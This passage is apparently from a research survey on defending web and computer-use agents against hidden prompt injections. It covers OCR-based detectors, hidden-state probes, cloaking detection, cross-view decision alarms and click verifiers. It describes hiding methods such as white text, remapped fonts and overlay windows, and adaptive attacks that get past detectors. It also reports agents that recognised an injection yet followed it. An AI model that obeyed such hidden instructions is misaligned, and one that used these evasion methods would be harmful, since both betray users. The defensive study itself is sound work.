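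Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, present a cheaper detector for agents that have only screenshots. It looks for two signs of an attack. The first is an unusually smooth image, measured by how much the brightness gradient $\nabla x$ varies across the screen:

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla x\rVert^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla x\rVert\right]\right)^2$$

SnapGuard treats a screenshot as suspicious if this value falls below a fixed threshold. For the second sign, it runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal faint text. It then searches the extracted text for phrases that ask for actions or credentials.

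On the *WAInjectBench* images, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and had an F1 of 0.75. GPT-4o caught 55% and had an F1 of 0.71, but it flagged almost no harmless images. SnapGuard flagged 9% of harmless images on average and 14% of harmless screenshots, and the screenshot figure matters most for a web agent. A simple login page also has a smooth image, which could explain some of these false alarms. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o.

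Du and colleagues also ran five text detectors on words extracted from the screenshots. The best caught 29% of the attacks and the others caught at most 7%, so extracting the words from a picture does not make text detectors suitable for checking it.

### Flagging a page if any view looks suspicious

A builder could run one detector on several views of a page and block the page if the detector flags any of them. GPT-OSS 20B catches 73.70% of the attacks with its best text view alone, and 87.68% when a flag on any of the three text views counts. The same rule raises DeepSeek V3.1's detection rate by 9.38 percentage points.

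Chen and colleagues don't report how many clean pages this rule would flag. If $f_i$ is the false-positive rate in view $i$, the combined rate must satisfy

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; f_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \sum_i f_i\right)$$

GPT-OSS 20B flags 30.34% of clean pages in HTML, 14.84% in Markdown and 34.95% in the tree. The combined rate, meaning the share flagged in at least one of the three, is therefore between 34.95% and 80.13%. It would be lowest if every clean page flagged in HTML or Markdown was also flagged in the tree, and highest if no page was flagged twice. If the errors were independent, it would be 61.4%.

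This range is too wide to show whether combining the views helps. On the balanced test, the combined accuracy would be between 53.8% and 76.4%, while Markdown alone gives 73.6%. The rule would beat Markdown alone only if it flagged fewer than about 40.5% of clean pages, which would require the false alarms in the three views to overlap almost completely.

*WAInjectBench* reports false-positive rates for a similar rule, which combines different detectors on one kind of input. When any text detector could raise a flag, the rate was 1.70%, against 1.08% for the worst single detector. With image detectors it was 13.82%, against 9.28%. Both combined rates are almost exactly what independent errors would produce. One model reading the same page three times probably repeats more of its mistakes than different models do, so GPT-OSS 20B's combined rate may well be below 61%, though nothing published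 shows that it is as low as 40%.

In *WAInjectBench*, requiring a majority of detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but it also cut recall for images to 1.2%, from 49.8% when a single detector's flag was enough.

Some of GPT-OSS 20B's gain could also come from variation between runs, because Chen and colleagues ran each model once per view. A fair test would compare three views with three runs of one view and set the thresholds so that both rules flag the same share of clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard would suit this test because it gives each page a score instead of a yes or no.

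### Following an injection after flagging it

Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out the user's task on each attacked page. A model followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged that page's Markdown version when asked to classify it.

A model that flags nearly every attack will have flagged most of the ones it follows, so the 74% is less surprising than it looks. How often a model follows an injection that it can recognise is more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 flagged 98% and 97% of the attacks in Markdown. Sonnet 5 followed about one in five of those it flagged and GPT-5.5 about one in fifty, so models that detect attacks almost equally well can differ tenfold in how often they follow them.

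The judging model counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a partial or unsuccessful one, so these rates don't measure harm. For example, it counted adopting a tone that only the injection had requested. The agents also had instructions to finish the task without asking for confirmation, which may have discouraged them from raising concerns.

In a separate test with 1,024 tasks, an attack counted as successful only if it met a goal set in advance. Software first tried the original injection, then revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something in the agent's workspace, such as a file or a message.

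| Agent | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, workspace changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

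The detector BrowseSafe-Guard slowed these attacks but didn't stop them. When it screened the Markdown for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. After eight attempts, adapted attacks had succeeded on 60.35% of tasks with the detector and 78.91% without it. After 64 attempts, they had succeeded on 84.18% with it and 93.55% without it. On clean pages, screening reduced the agent's task completion rate from 97.85% to 91.21%.

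The attacks had to get past a detector that read only one view. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether an injection revised to pass in Markdown would also pass in the tree and the screenshot.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a hidden-state probe, to detect injections from a model's internal state before it answers, instead of asking the model whether a page is suspicious. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked example gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. One probe could cover every view of a page if the model represented an injection the same way in text and in a picture.

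*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests probes for detecting injections, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 recorded web tasks. The injections were placed in a banner on the screenshot, in the accessibility tree or in the output of a tool. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of injection had an AUC of 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for the tree and 0.771 for tool output. A probe trained on both tree and tool-output injections had an AUC of 0.512 on banners (95% interval 0.399 to 0.618), which is no better than guessing.

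In the other direction, a probe trained on banners and tool output scored 0.592 on the tree, and one trained on banners and the tree scored 0.752 on tool output. Both probes were also trained on one kind of text, so the results don't show how a probe trained only on pictures would score.

Further tests show that the banner probe's high score is not good evidence that it detects malicious content. Li and colleagues replaced the words in each banner with gibberish of the same length, colour and position. The probe separated these banners from clean pages just as well (0.998), but not from the malicious banners (0.489). It did somewhat better at separating malicious banners from harmless instructions (0.718), so meaning may have played some part.

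The text results have a similar problem. Four simple measurements, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, perfectly separated attacked inputs from clean ones. When Li and colleagues added harmless text of similar length to the tree, the probe rated it more suspicious than the injection in 70% of tasks.

The failure to carry over from text to pictures is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents injections, because a probe that has learned to detect added text would not be expected to work on a banner. The results are also imprecise because the test set has only 20 tasks.

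Larger experiments found text signals that generalize better to new data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The best probes scored 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from the training data. Probes for Qwen3-8B trained on English text scored 0.940 on Chinese text. Dong and colleagues argue that small training sets, like the one Li and colleagues used, encourage probes to learn shortcuts.

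Larger training sets may not remove every shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes can pass the usual tests by tracking how far along the conversation is and how much text the agent has just read. It recommends training on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless text that resembles an attack. BrowseSafe++ would suit a test across views because it pairs every attacked page with a clean version. A researcher could train a probe on the Markdown versions of some pairs and test it on screenshots of others.

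A signal that detects injections well may still be poor at predicting whether the attack will work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on two open models, using text alone. PIShield checks the model's internal state at the end of the prompt for signs of an injection. On a Qwen model, it scored 0.898 for attacks that failed but only 0.637 for attacks that succeeded. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. A builder who wants to stop harmful actions may therefore learn more from tracking the model's attention than from checking its internal state for an injection.

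Models can also identify an attack and fail to act on it. Gupta and Tembey cite 634 steps in which Dong and colleagues' probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of them, Qwen3-8B explicitly identified the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't mention the risk.

Dong and colleagues narrowed this gap by starting the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections whenever the probe raised a flag. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

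## Comparing page text with the rendered screen

A detector that reads only a page's text or only its picture has to judge an instruction by its wording. Comparing the two gives another way to detect a hidden instruction, because it is in the text but not on the screen. Software can look for this mismatch without running the agent, by extracting the text, taking a picture of the page and checking one against the other.

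### Cloaking, the older version of the problem

Search engines have dealt with a similar problem for about two decades. In a practice called cloaking, a site sends one page to a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, and a different page to human visitors. Cloaking can help a shop that sells counterfeit handbags rank well without the crawler ever receiving the shop's page. *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (2012) distinguishes syntactic cloaking, where the two copies merely differ, from semantic cloaking, where the difference is meant to deceive the ranking algorithm. Comparing the two copies is enough to find syntactic cloaking, but semantic cloaking is harder to detect because honest pages also change between visits.

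Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, handled this by learning how much each page changes on its own. Their server fetches a page several times as a crawler, turns each copy into a 64-bit fingerprint and groups the fingerprints into clusters. Similar pages have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. When a user arrives from a search engine, a browser extension computes the fingerprint of the user's copy and flags the page if, for every cluster $k$,

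$$d_k > R + \mu_k + T\sigma_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance in bits from the user's copy to the centre of the cluster, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the crawler's copies to that centre. $T$ sets how strict the test is, and $R$ allows for constant honest differences, such as advertisements that only visitors receive. For text, Duan and colleagues set $R$ to 15 and $T$ to 2.1. If the crawler's copies are on average 3 bits from the centre, with a standard deviation of 2, the test flags the user's copy only when it is more than 22.2 bits away. Combined with a second fingerprint, taken from the page's tags, the method caught 97.1% of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest ones.

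This works when a site swaps the whole page, but an injection may be one sentence among a thousand words, which would barely change the fingerprint.

In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues fetched each page three times with each of 11 browser set-ups and compared the screenshots, text and code. Their classifier measured differences between set-ups relative to differences between repeat fetches with the same set-up, much as excess disagreement allows for an agent's own noise. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of ordinary sites as cloaked and missed 18% of cloaked ones. Removing the screenshot comparison increased misses more than removing any other kind of comparison, even though screenshots were among the weakest signals when used alone.

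Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes of a Human, Eyes of a Program*, compared the displayed page with the data the server sent during the same visit. They looked for displayed words that appeared nowhere in that data, because their absence suggests that a script disguised them. They found such words on 262 of 149,700 pages. After a manual review, they classed 199 of these pages as malicious, 56 as benign and seven as questionable.

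The share of flagged pages that were malicious depended heavily on where the pages came from. In a feed chosen to contain many fake antivirus pages, 102 of the 107 flagged pages were malicious. Among the home pages of 81,000 popular sites, 52 of the 58 flagged pages were benign. The same mismatch can therefore be strong evidence of an attack in one setting and weak evidence in another.

With ordinary cloaking, a person who clicks on the search result sees the other copy of the page and may notice the difference, but an agent's user sees only the agent's answer. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested how often sites serve agents a different copy. They fetched pages from popular sites under the names of AI agents and under Chrome's name, within a minute or two of each other, and kept everything else the same.

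A comparison with one Chrome copy flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of sites when the second visitor used an AI name. But it also flagged 7.2% when the second visitor was Chrome again, so nearly all of these differences were ordinary changes. Chen and colleagues then set the thresholds from repeated Chrome visits, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.9%. The improved method still found 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages. It counts words that appear in the agent's copy but in neither of two Chrome copies. Without this count, it missed most added text.

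Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered their content for a visitor with an AI name, depending on the name, compared with 2.9% for an unknown bot. A manual review found only four sites with text that was addressed to AI and never sent to browsers. One was a major news publisher that sent agents a bank's sponsored copy.

Comparing the copies of a page that a site sends to different visitors can't reveal an instruction that the site sends to everyone and hides with styling. On 77 sites, the copy sent to the agent contained text that matched a list of phrasings aimed at AI, and 76 of those sites sent the same text to ordinary browsers. Software has to compare the text of a copy with a picture of that copy to find out whether a person could see such text.

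### How PhantomLint works

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, presents a tool that does this for PDF files and web pages. It applies the idea behind metamorphic testing: extracting the text and reading the picture should give the same words. The tool works in seven steps:

1. Divide the page into blocks. On a web page, each text node, meaning a continuous run of text in the DOM, is a block.
2. Search each block for wording that resembles an instruction to an AI. A small language model compares short stretches of the text with ten stock phrases. If nothing matches, the tool moves on to the next block.
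3. Find the smallest area of the rendered page that the block occupies.
4. Cut that area out of the picture of the page.
5. Read it with OCR.
6. List the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR result.
7. Report only the words that are both suspicious and missing.

If $S$ is the suspicious part of a block, $t$ its full text and $o$ the text that OCR finds, the tool reports

$$S \cap (t \setminus o)$$

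Take an invented product page for the desk lamp, with four blocks. Assume that the filter in step 2 recognises both instructions.

| Block | Suspicious? | What OCR finds | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | no | not needed | no |
| Visible note asking AI assistants to quote prices with tax | yes | the whole note | no |
| White text on white, telling AI assistants to recommend only this lamp | yes | nothing | yes |
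| Off-screen text telling blind users that a link opens the photo gallery | no | not needed | no |

A detector that flagged only unseen instructions would flag just the third block, the white text. Checking only for instructions would also flag the second block, and checking only for unseen text would also flag the fourth.

Step 3 matters when the same words appear twice. If the white text repeated part of the visible note, OCR of the whole page would find those words in the note and wrongly count the white text as visible. OCR of only the small area where the white text should be would not find them. Text placed off the page has no area to cut out, so OCR returns nothing and the whole block counts as unseen.

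OCR can also pick up text that a person wouldn't notice. Tesseract, the OCR program Murray used, recognised off-white letters on white, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. The detector by Du and colleagues instead makes faint text more visible, because they want to find anything the agent might read, while Murray wants to know what the user can see.

### What PhantomLint found

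Murray first hid instructions in 26 test documents (16 PDFs and ten web pages) using nine methods, including matching colours, covered text and remapped fonts. PhantomLint found all of them. Murray then collected 119 real documents containing instructions to AI, mostly CVs and research papers. The instructions were hidden in 113 of these, and PhantomLint found at least part of the hidden instruction in each. It flagged none of the other six, whose instructions were visible.

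This is better evidence for the OCR comparison than for the filter. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for known injection phrases, and the filter's list includes some of the same phrases. An instruction with unusual wording would have been less likely both to turn up in the search and to match the list, so the perfect score doesn't measure how often the filter would miss new wording.

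To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on all 3,257 available papers accepted for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, a rate of 0.092% (95% interval about 0.02% to 0.27%). OCR had misread letters from outside the English alphabet in two of the papers and a long passage in very small type in the third. In all three, the misread text was next to wording that resembled an injection.

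The conference organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in these files. The papers' authors may have removed them before publication. Murray doesn't report separately checking the papers that the tool passed, so this test measures false alarms but not misses.

On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the real-world collection. A recruiter screening CVs could accept that delay, but an agent that opened ten product pages would wait more than seven minutes, even at the faster rate.

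### Honest reasons for a mismatch

The false-alarm test contained no web pages, and only two web pages in the whole evaluation had no hidden instruction: a blog post and an archived email. A conference paper has a fixed layout, mostly dark type on white, and little reason to contain text that its readers can't see, whereas web pages contain such text by design and keep changing while software examines them.

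| Cause | What the comparison finds | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text for screen readers | Words with no visible place on the page | Recognise common labels |
| Collapsed menus and tabs | Words that appear only after a click | Open them and compare again |
| Content below the fold | Everything under the bottom edge of the window | Take a picture of the full page |
| Lazy loading | Text in one view that has not yet appeared in the other | Scroll, wait and capture both again |
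| Cookie banners | Text covered by the banner | Close the banner and compare again |
| Rotating headlines, prices or ads | Different words in the text and the picture | Capture both at the same moment |
| Small type or unfamiliar letters | Visible words that OCR misreads | Enlarge the picture or change the OCR language |

The cloaking studies had similar problems. Invernizzi and colleagues traced false alarms to sites whose content had changed between visits, to pages that hadn't finished loading, and to a security service that sometimes showed a "checking your browser" screen instead of the page. Some site owners also disguise text for good reasons. Corbetta and colleagues found email addresses that scripts had hidden from spammers' address-collecting programs, and had to set their detector to ignore these addresses.

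The remedies can create new problems. If the software ignores all text for screen readers, an attacker can put an instruction in that text. Waiting for late content makes every check longer, adding 30 seconds per page in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues. Opening every menu may trigger actions that the user didn't want.

### What the filter for suspicious text lets through

The filter keeps most honest mismatches from becoming alarms. Let $a$ be the share of harmless blocks that look suspicious, and $b$ the share of those that the comparison wrongly counts as hidden instructions because nobody can see them or OCR misreads them. If the blocks are independent, a harmless page with $n$ blocks raises at least one false alarm with probability

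$$1 - (1 - ab)^n$$

Suppose a shop's page has 500 blocks, one block in 1,000 looks suspicious, and one in ten of those is unseen. The probability of a false alarm on that page is then about 5%, more than 50 times the rate on conference papers. These numbers are invented, but they show how a long page can produce a false alarm even when each block is very unlikely to. Without the filter, a false alarm on such a page would be practically certain, because one block in ten would be unseen. Even 5% would be too high for a tool that blocks pages, since real attacks are so rare.

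The filter also limits how many attacks the tool can catch. Most of PhantomLint's ten phrases concern paper reviews or job applications, and a shop's hidden request that an agent choose its lamp may not resemble any of them. Builders can add phrases, but each new phrase may also match honest text, such as a consent form that tells the user what to accept.

Some deceptive text contains no instructions. If the code gives the lamp's price as €49 and the screen shows €94, the mismatch could lead an agent to make the wrong purchase, but a filter for instructions wouldn't check the price. Checking prices, quantities and delivery terms in every block would catch these mismatches, but it would require more OCR.

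Other attacks never reach the filter because PhantomLint examines only text nodes. It doesn't cover instructions in comments or in the attributes that hold accessibility labels, and it misses words that exist only in the picture. On LayerX's test page, where only the screen showed the dangerous steps, PhantomLint would find nothing suspicious in the harmless story in the code and would never run OCR.

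A builder could replace PhantomLint's phrase list with a trained detector, but Murray tried one, LLM Guard, and found the list more accurate. Any detector used this way would also limit what PhantomLint can catch, because it can't report a block that its filter didn't flag. In the PDF benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, a text detector called PromptGuard detected only 25.2% of the hidden injections. With PromptGuard as its filter, PhantomLint could have caught at most 25.2% of them, however good its OCR.

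Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector weighs a text's wording together with signs that it is hidden, so strong evidence of one can make up for weak evidence of the other. It caught 971 of 973 attacked files but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4.0%. That false-alarm rate is far higher than PhantomLint's on papers, although many of the harmless files in this test were deliberate look-alikes of attacked ones.

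Their detector also depends on having seen similar attacks in training. When they left one family of hiding methods out of the training data, it ranked the attacked file above its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. PhantomLint's OCR step doesn't have this weakness because it checks only whether the words are visible, not how they were hidden.

### Giving the agent only what is on the screen

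A builder can try to keep hidden text away from the agent instead of raising an alarm. The simplest way is to give the agent only screenshots, which *Whose Agent Are You?* describes as close to what a person sees. This keeps out most hidden text, but not faint words that the model can read and the user can't. Agents in some benchmarks also completed fewer tasks with screenshots than with the tree.

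Another option is to remove hidden elements from the code. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes software that deletes scripts, style sheets and any element whose style is `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`. Together with other trimming, this shortens the input by up to 85%. It is meant to save tokens and stop the model from trying to use hidden controls.

These rules leave large gaps as a defence. Text that is tiny, covered, off the screen or the same colour as its background stays in the input. Low contrast was the most common sign of hiding in Khodayari and colleagues' survey, so the rules would miss much of the hidden text on real websites. The software also keeps custom data attributes, which browsers don't normally display. Chen and colleagues' stricter definition of visible text also excludes transparent, zero-size and off-screen text. But each rule covers one way of hiding text,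 and a remapped font passes all of them because the browser still draws the text, only with different shapes.

The software could use OCR to filter the page's text, passing a block to the agent only if OCR finds its words on the screen. This needs no list of suspicious phrases, and it would remove a hidden false price as well as a hidden instruction. An OCR error would remove a few words instead of blocking the whole page. However, the software would have to run OCR on every block, while PhantomLint runs it only on the suspicious ones.

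The agent would also lose useful text. On the desk lamp's checkout page, a strict rule would delete the order button's label, which a sighted user never sees, and leave the agent to interpret the tick. The agent would have to open menus to learn what was in them, as a person does. Unless the software recorded what it removed, the user would never learn that a site had tried to influence the agent.

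Neither an alarm nor a cleaned page helps when the deception is the same in both views, as with a fake dialog made of ordinary page elements. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested checking a model's reading of the screen against the DOM. This stopped some attacks but failed when the attacker could shape both the screen and the DOM, and broader checks interfered with ordinary tasks.

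## Comparing the decisions made from different views

Many differences between a page's text and its picture don't affect what an agent does. If hidden text tells blind users that a link opens a photo gallery, an agent ordering the desk lamp will press the same button with or without it. Software can ignore such differences by comparing the agent's decisions instead of the page's content. This decision alarm would work in four steps:

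1. Capture the accessibility tree and the screenshot at the same moment.
2. Give each view to a separate run of the model, with the same task and a history in neutral text.
3. Work out what each proposed action would do, including any text or amount it would enter.
4. Carry out the action if the two match. Otherwise stop, try again or ask the user.

Suppose the user sets a limit of €50, and the lamp is listed at €49 in the code but €94 on the screen. The agent orders the lamp when it reads the tree and declines when it reads the screenshot, and this difference triggers the alarm.

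No published study appears to have tested this design on agents, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The case for it relies on arithmetic and on tests of related methods.

### The nearest tested methods

Foerster and colleagues trace their checks on agents to N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which several independently written programs solve the same problem and a disagreement between their outputs signals a fault. A variant from 1988 gives one program the same input in different forms, to expose errors that a single form would hide. The decision alarm applies this variant to the different views of a page.

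The agent that Foerster and colleagues built already collects most of the information such an alarm needs. It looks for each button in both the screenshot and the DOM, but it clicks if either search succeeds, so conflicting results don't by themselves stop the agent.

*MELON* (2025) presents a defence that also compares two decisions, but treats agreement as the warning sign. As *MetaPI* (2026) describes it, the defence repeats each step without the user's task. It puts the outputs of the agent's tools into an invented file and instructs the model to act on anything it finds there. If the agent proposes similar actions with and without the user's task, the action probably came from the content it read and not from the user. The agent reads the same content in both runs, so this method can't reveal a conflict between views.

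In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), several models each propose an action, read one another's proposals and then vote, with confident votes given more weight. They all work from the same screenshot, so a deceptive picture could mislead the whole committee. The discussion round would also suit a security check poorly, because a model misled by an attack could persuade the others to choose the same action. A decision alarm has to keep the two runs separate until both have chosen.

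### How many attacks the alarm can catch

Say that an attack captures a decision if the agent chooses the attacker's action from that view. Let $a$ be the probability that it captures the decision from the text, $b$ the probability that it captures the decision from the screenshot, and $c$ the probability that it captures both. It captures only the text decision with probability $a - c$ and only the screenshot decision with probability $b - c$. The alarm fires in those two cases:

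$$P(\text{alarm}) = (a - c) + (b - c) = a + b - 2c$$

With probability $c$, the agent chooses the attacker's action in both runs, so the comparison raises no alarm and the attack succeeds. This assumes that the two runs lead to the same action when the attack controls both decisions, and also when it controls neither.

Take $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.35$. These are close to the leak rates in the Gemma experiment, though that agent always read both views, so the numbers are only an illustration. The result depends on how much the captures overlap:

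| Overlap | $c$ | Alarm fires | Attack goes through | Neither decision captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Independent | 0.0875 | 42.5% | 8.75% | 48.75% |
| Nested | 0.25 | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Captures are nested if every attack that works through the text also works through the screenshot. In that case, the attack succeeds 25% of the time, the same rate as against an agent that reads only the text. The user would put up with the interruptions and be no better off than with the text-only agent.

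The two decisions will probably share some errors, because the same model makes both and may have the same weakness in each. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that independently generated programs can fail repeatedly in the same place, perhaps because part of the specification is hard for agents to interpret. Using a different model for each view might reduce the shared errors, but the two models would probably disagree more often on harmless pages.

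The alarm is more useful against a mixture of attacks. Since $c$ can't exceed $a$ or $b$, the alarm never lets through more attacks than the safer view would, and the builder doesn't have to know in advance which view that is. Suppose half of the attacks use hidden text, which captures 50% of text decisions and no screenshot decisions. The other half use fake dialogs, which capture 10% of text decisions and 50% of screenshot decisions, and every fake dialog that captures the text decision also captures the screenshot decision. An agent that reads only the text then falls for 30% of the attacks, one that reads only the screenshot falls for 25%, and one that uses the alarm falls for 5%.

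### Why most alarms would be false

An agent may choose different actions from different views of a page even when the page is clean, as it does in ordinary tasks and purchases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, 10 of them under attack, and an alarm goes off whenever the views lead to different actions. Suppose also that the alarm catches 60% of the attacks and goes off on 9% of the harmless steps. The most consistent model in the REST benchmark failed to give the same answer in all three forms about 9% of the time.

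The alarm then catches 6 attacks and fires on $9{,}990 \times 0.09 \approx 899$ harmless steps. That makes about 905 alarms, of which about one in 151 is a real attack.

The same calculation looks very different with a false-positive rate of 0.092%, the rate that Murray measured for PhantomLint:

| | 9% false positives | 0.092% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 6 | 6 |
| Attacks missed | 4 | 4 |
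| False alarms | 899 | 9 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.7% | 40% |
| Time to review the alarms, at 30 seconds each | 7.5 hours | 8 minutes |

A user could reasonably look into every alarm if two in five were real, but if only one in 151 were real, most people would soon approve everything without reading it. The number of missed attacks is the same in both cases.

Murray's rate is for whole conference papers, not for an agent's steps. There is no evidence that comparing decisions could achieve a rate close to it. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the decisions from the two views could differ on only about 0.06% of harmless steps.

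Attacks may also be much rarer than one step in a thousand. If they are as rare as the injections in Common Crawl, even a false-positive rate of 0.092% would produce roughly 190 false alarms for each real one.

False alarms add up over a task, as they do for injection detectors. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) shows that if a check wrongly stops each harmless step independently with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, a harmless task of $T$ steps finishes undisturbed with a probability of at most $(1 - \epsilon)^T$. About 15% of harmless 20-step tasks would finish undisturbed at a false-alarm rate of 9% per step, compared with about 98% at 0.092%.

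### Verifiers that check a proposed click

An agent can have a verifier check the action it has already chosen, rather than make the whole decision twice. Foerster and colleagues tested two such verifiers on computer-use agents. In their system, a planner writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. The planner never receives the screen, so an injection can't add an action to the plan. A separate perception model finds buttons and answers the questions about the screen that are written into the plan. An attacker can still send the agent down the wrong branch by misleading the perception model, for example by making it mistake an advertisement for a cookie banner.

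DOM Consistency, one of the verifiers, gives another model the DOM, the coordinates of the proposed click and the instruction that led to it. That model checks for problems, such as a click that would land inside an advertisement. Multi-Modal Consensus, another verifier, gives a model, typically from a different company, the screenshot, the instruction and the perception model's answer. If a verifier detects a possible attack, the agent halts and returns a record of the run to the user.

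Foerster and colleagues tested each verifier on ten attacks with fake cookie banners and on 17 harmless tasks:

| Verifier | Attacks caught | Harmless Chrome tasks flagged | Other harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 9 |

The two verifiers faced different versions of the attack, so the table doesn't show which is better. The samples are also tiny, so six catches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Some attacks may have failed for another reason. Foerster and colleagues report that the attack didn't work when the plan searched only for buttons.

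In all but one of the false alarms, a verifier flagged a genuine cookie banner as fake. In the other, DOM Consistency flagged a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay. The counts cover up to five attempts at each task. DOM Consistency flagged no Chrome task on the first attempt, but it had flagged three of the eight by the third. The counts therefore give rates per task, which can't replace the 9% rate per step in the calculation above.

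Attackers who adapted to these verifiers got past them.

The verifiers also greatly increased token use. With the plan alone, the system used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. DOM Consistency raised this to 5.0 times, and Multi-Modal Consensus to 6.6 times.

A verifier has an advantage over a second independent decision because it only has to judge whether a click is acceptable, so it needn't reject the agent's choice of one of two equally good links. But its input includes the perception model's proposal, and a plausible explanation of a bad click may lead it to accept that click. A second run that chooses without seeing the proposal avoids this risk.

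*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs much less computation. The check cuts out the area around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with stored descriptions of permitted and restricted intentions. The whole process takes about 14 milliseconds per click.

Different ways of combining the image and the text were tested on 260 real screenshots, each with one correct click and three simulated wrong ones. When the check relied on the image and used the text only to block more clicks, it caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. When the image and the text had to agree, it caught 69.9% and blocked 28.5%. The text alone rejected about a quarter of the correct clicks, and requiring agreement carried its errors into the combined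 result. An alarm that goes off when the two views lead to different decisions has the same weakness, because an agent that often makes mistakes in one view will keep setting it off.

In another test, Liu and colleagues used 20 scenarios in which the same plain button, such as "Send", could be safe or harmful. The text check caught every harmful click and the image check caught none, so a rule that blocked a click only when both flagged it would have caught none. The check also depends heavily on its stored examples. When they took its examples of harmful instructions from one benchmark and tested it on another, it rejected every harmless instruction.

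### Attacks that reach both views

The decision alarm works best against attacks that affect only one view, such as hidden text or faint words in an image. It is weaker against a misleading product review, which changes both views without any special effort by the attacker.

*MobileInject* (2026) tested phone agents that received a screenshot and a text description of the screen together. It put the same injected instruction in the screenshot, in the text or in both. Attacks succeeded more often, and the agents completed fewer of the user's tasks, when the instruction was in both than when it was in only one. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain this, since the study includes controls that repeat the instruction the same number of times. The agents may have trusted the instruction more because the two sources matched.

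Separate runs prevent this kind of reinforcement because neither run receives the other view. They still fail if the instruction is convincing enough in each view on its own. An attacker who knows about the alarm has a reason to prefer attacks with a high $c$ over attacks that work very well in only one view. Attack rates measured on agents without an alarm are therefore a poor guide to how often the alarm would fail to go off against such an attacker.

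### Changes between observation and click

Both decisions can be right when the agent makes them but wrong by the time it clicks, because the page can change in between. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2. A decision alarm doesn't protect against changes during the delay, since both of its views are equally out of date. It can even make the problem worse, because Xu estimates that a second model call would add about 5 seconds unless the two calls run at the same time.

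In Xu's tests, the attacker already had a program running on the user's computer, a much stronger position than controlling a web page. The program changed the screen one second after the screenshot. When it raised a window over an order button, it intercepted Claude's click in all 45 trials. Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, so the same attack worked on GPT-4o in only 57.8% of trials and never on Qwen3.6-plus. An invisible change to the web page redirected the clicks of all three models in at least 91% of trials.

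Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the earlier screenshot, checks whether more than 0.2% of the other pixels have changed, and looks for suspicious new windows. In the main tests, with Claude, the results were:

| Type of change | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
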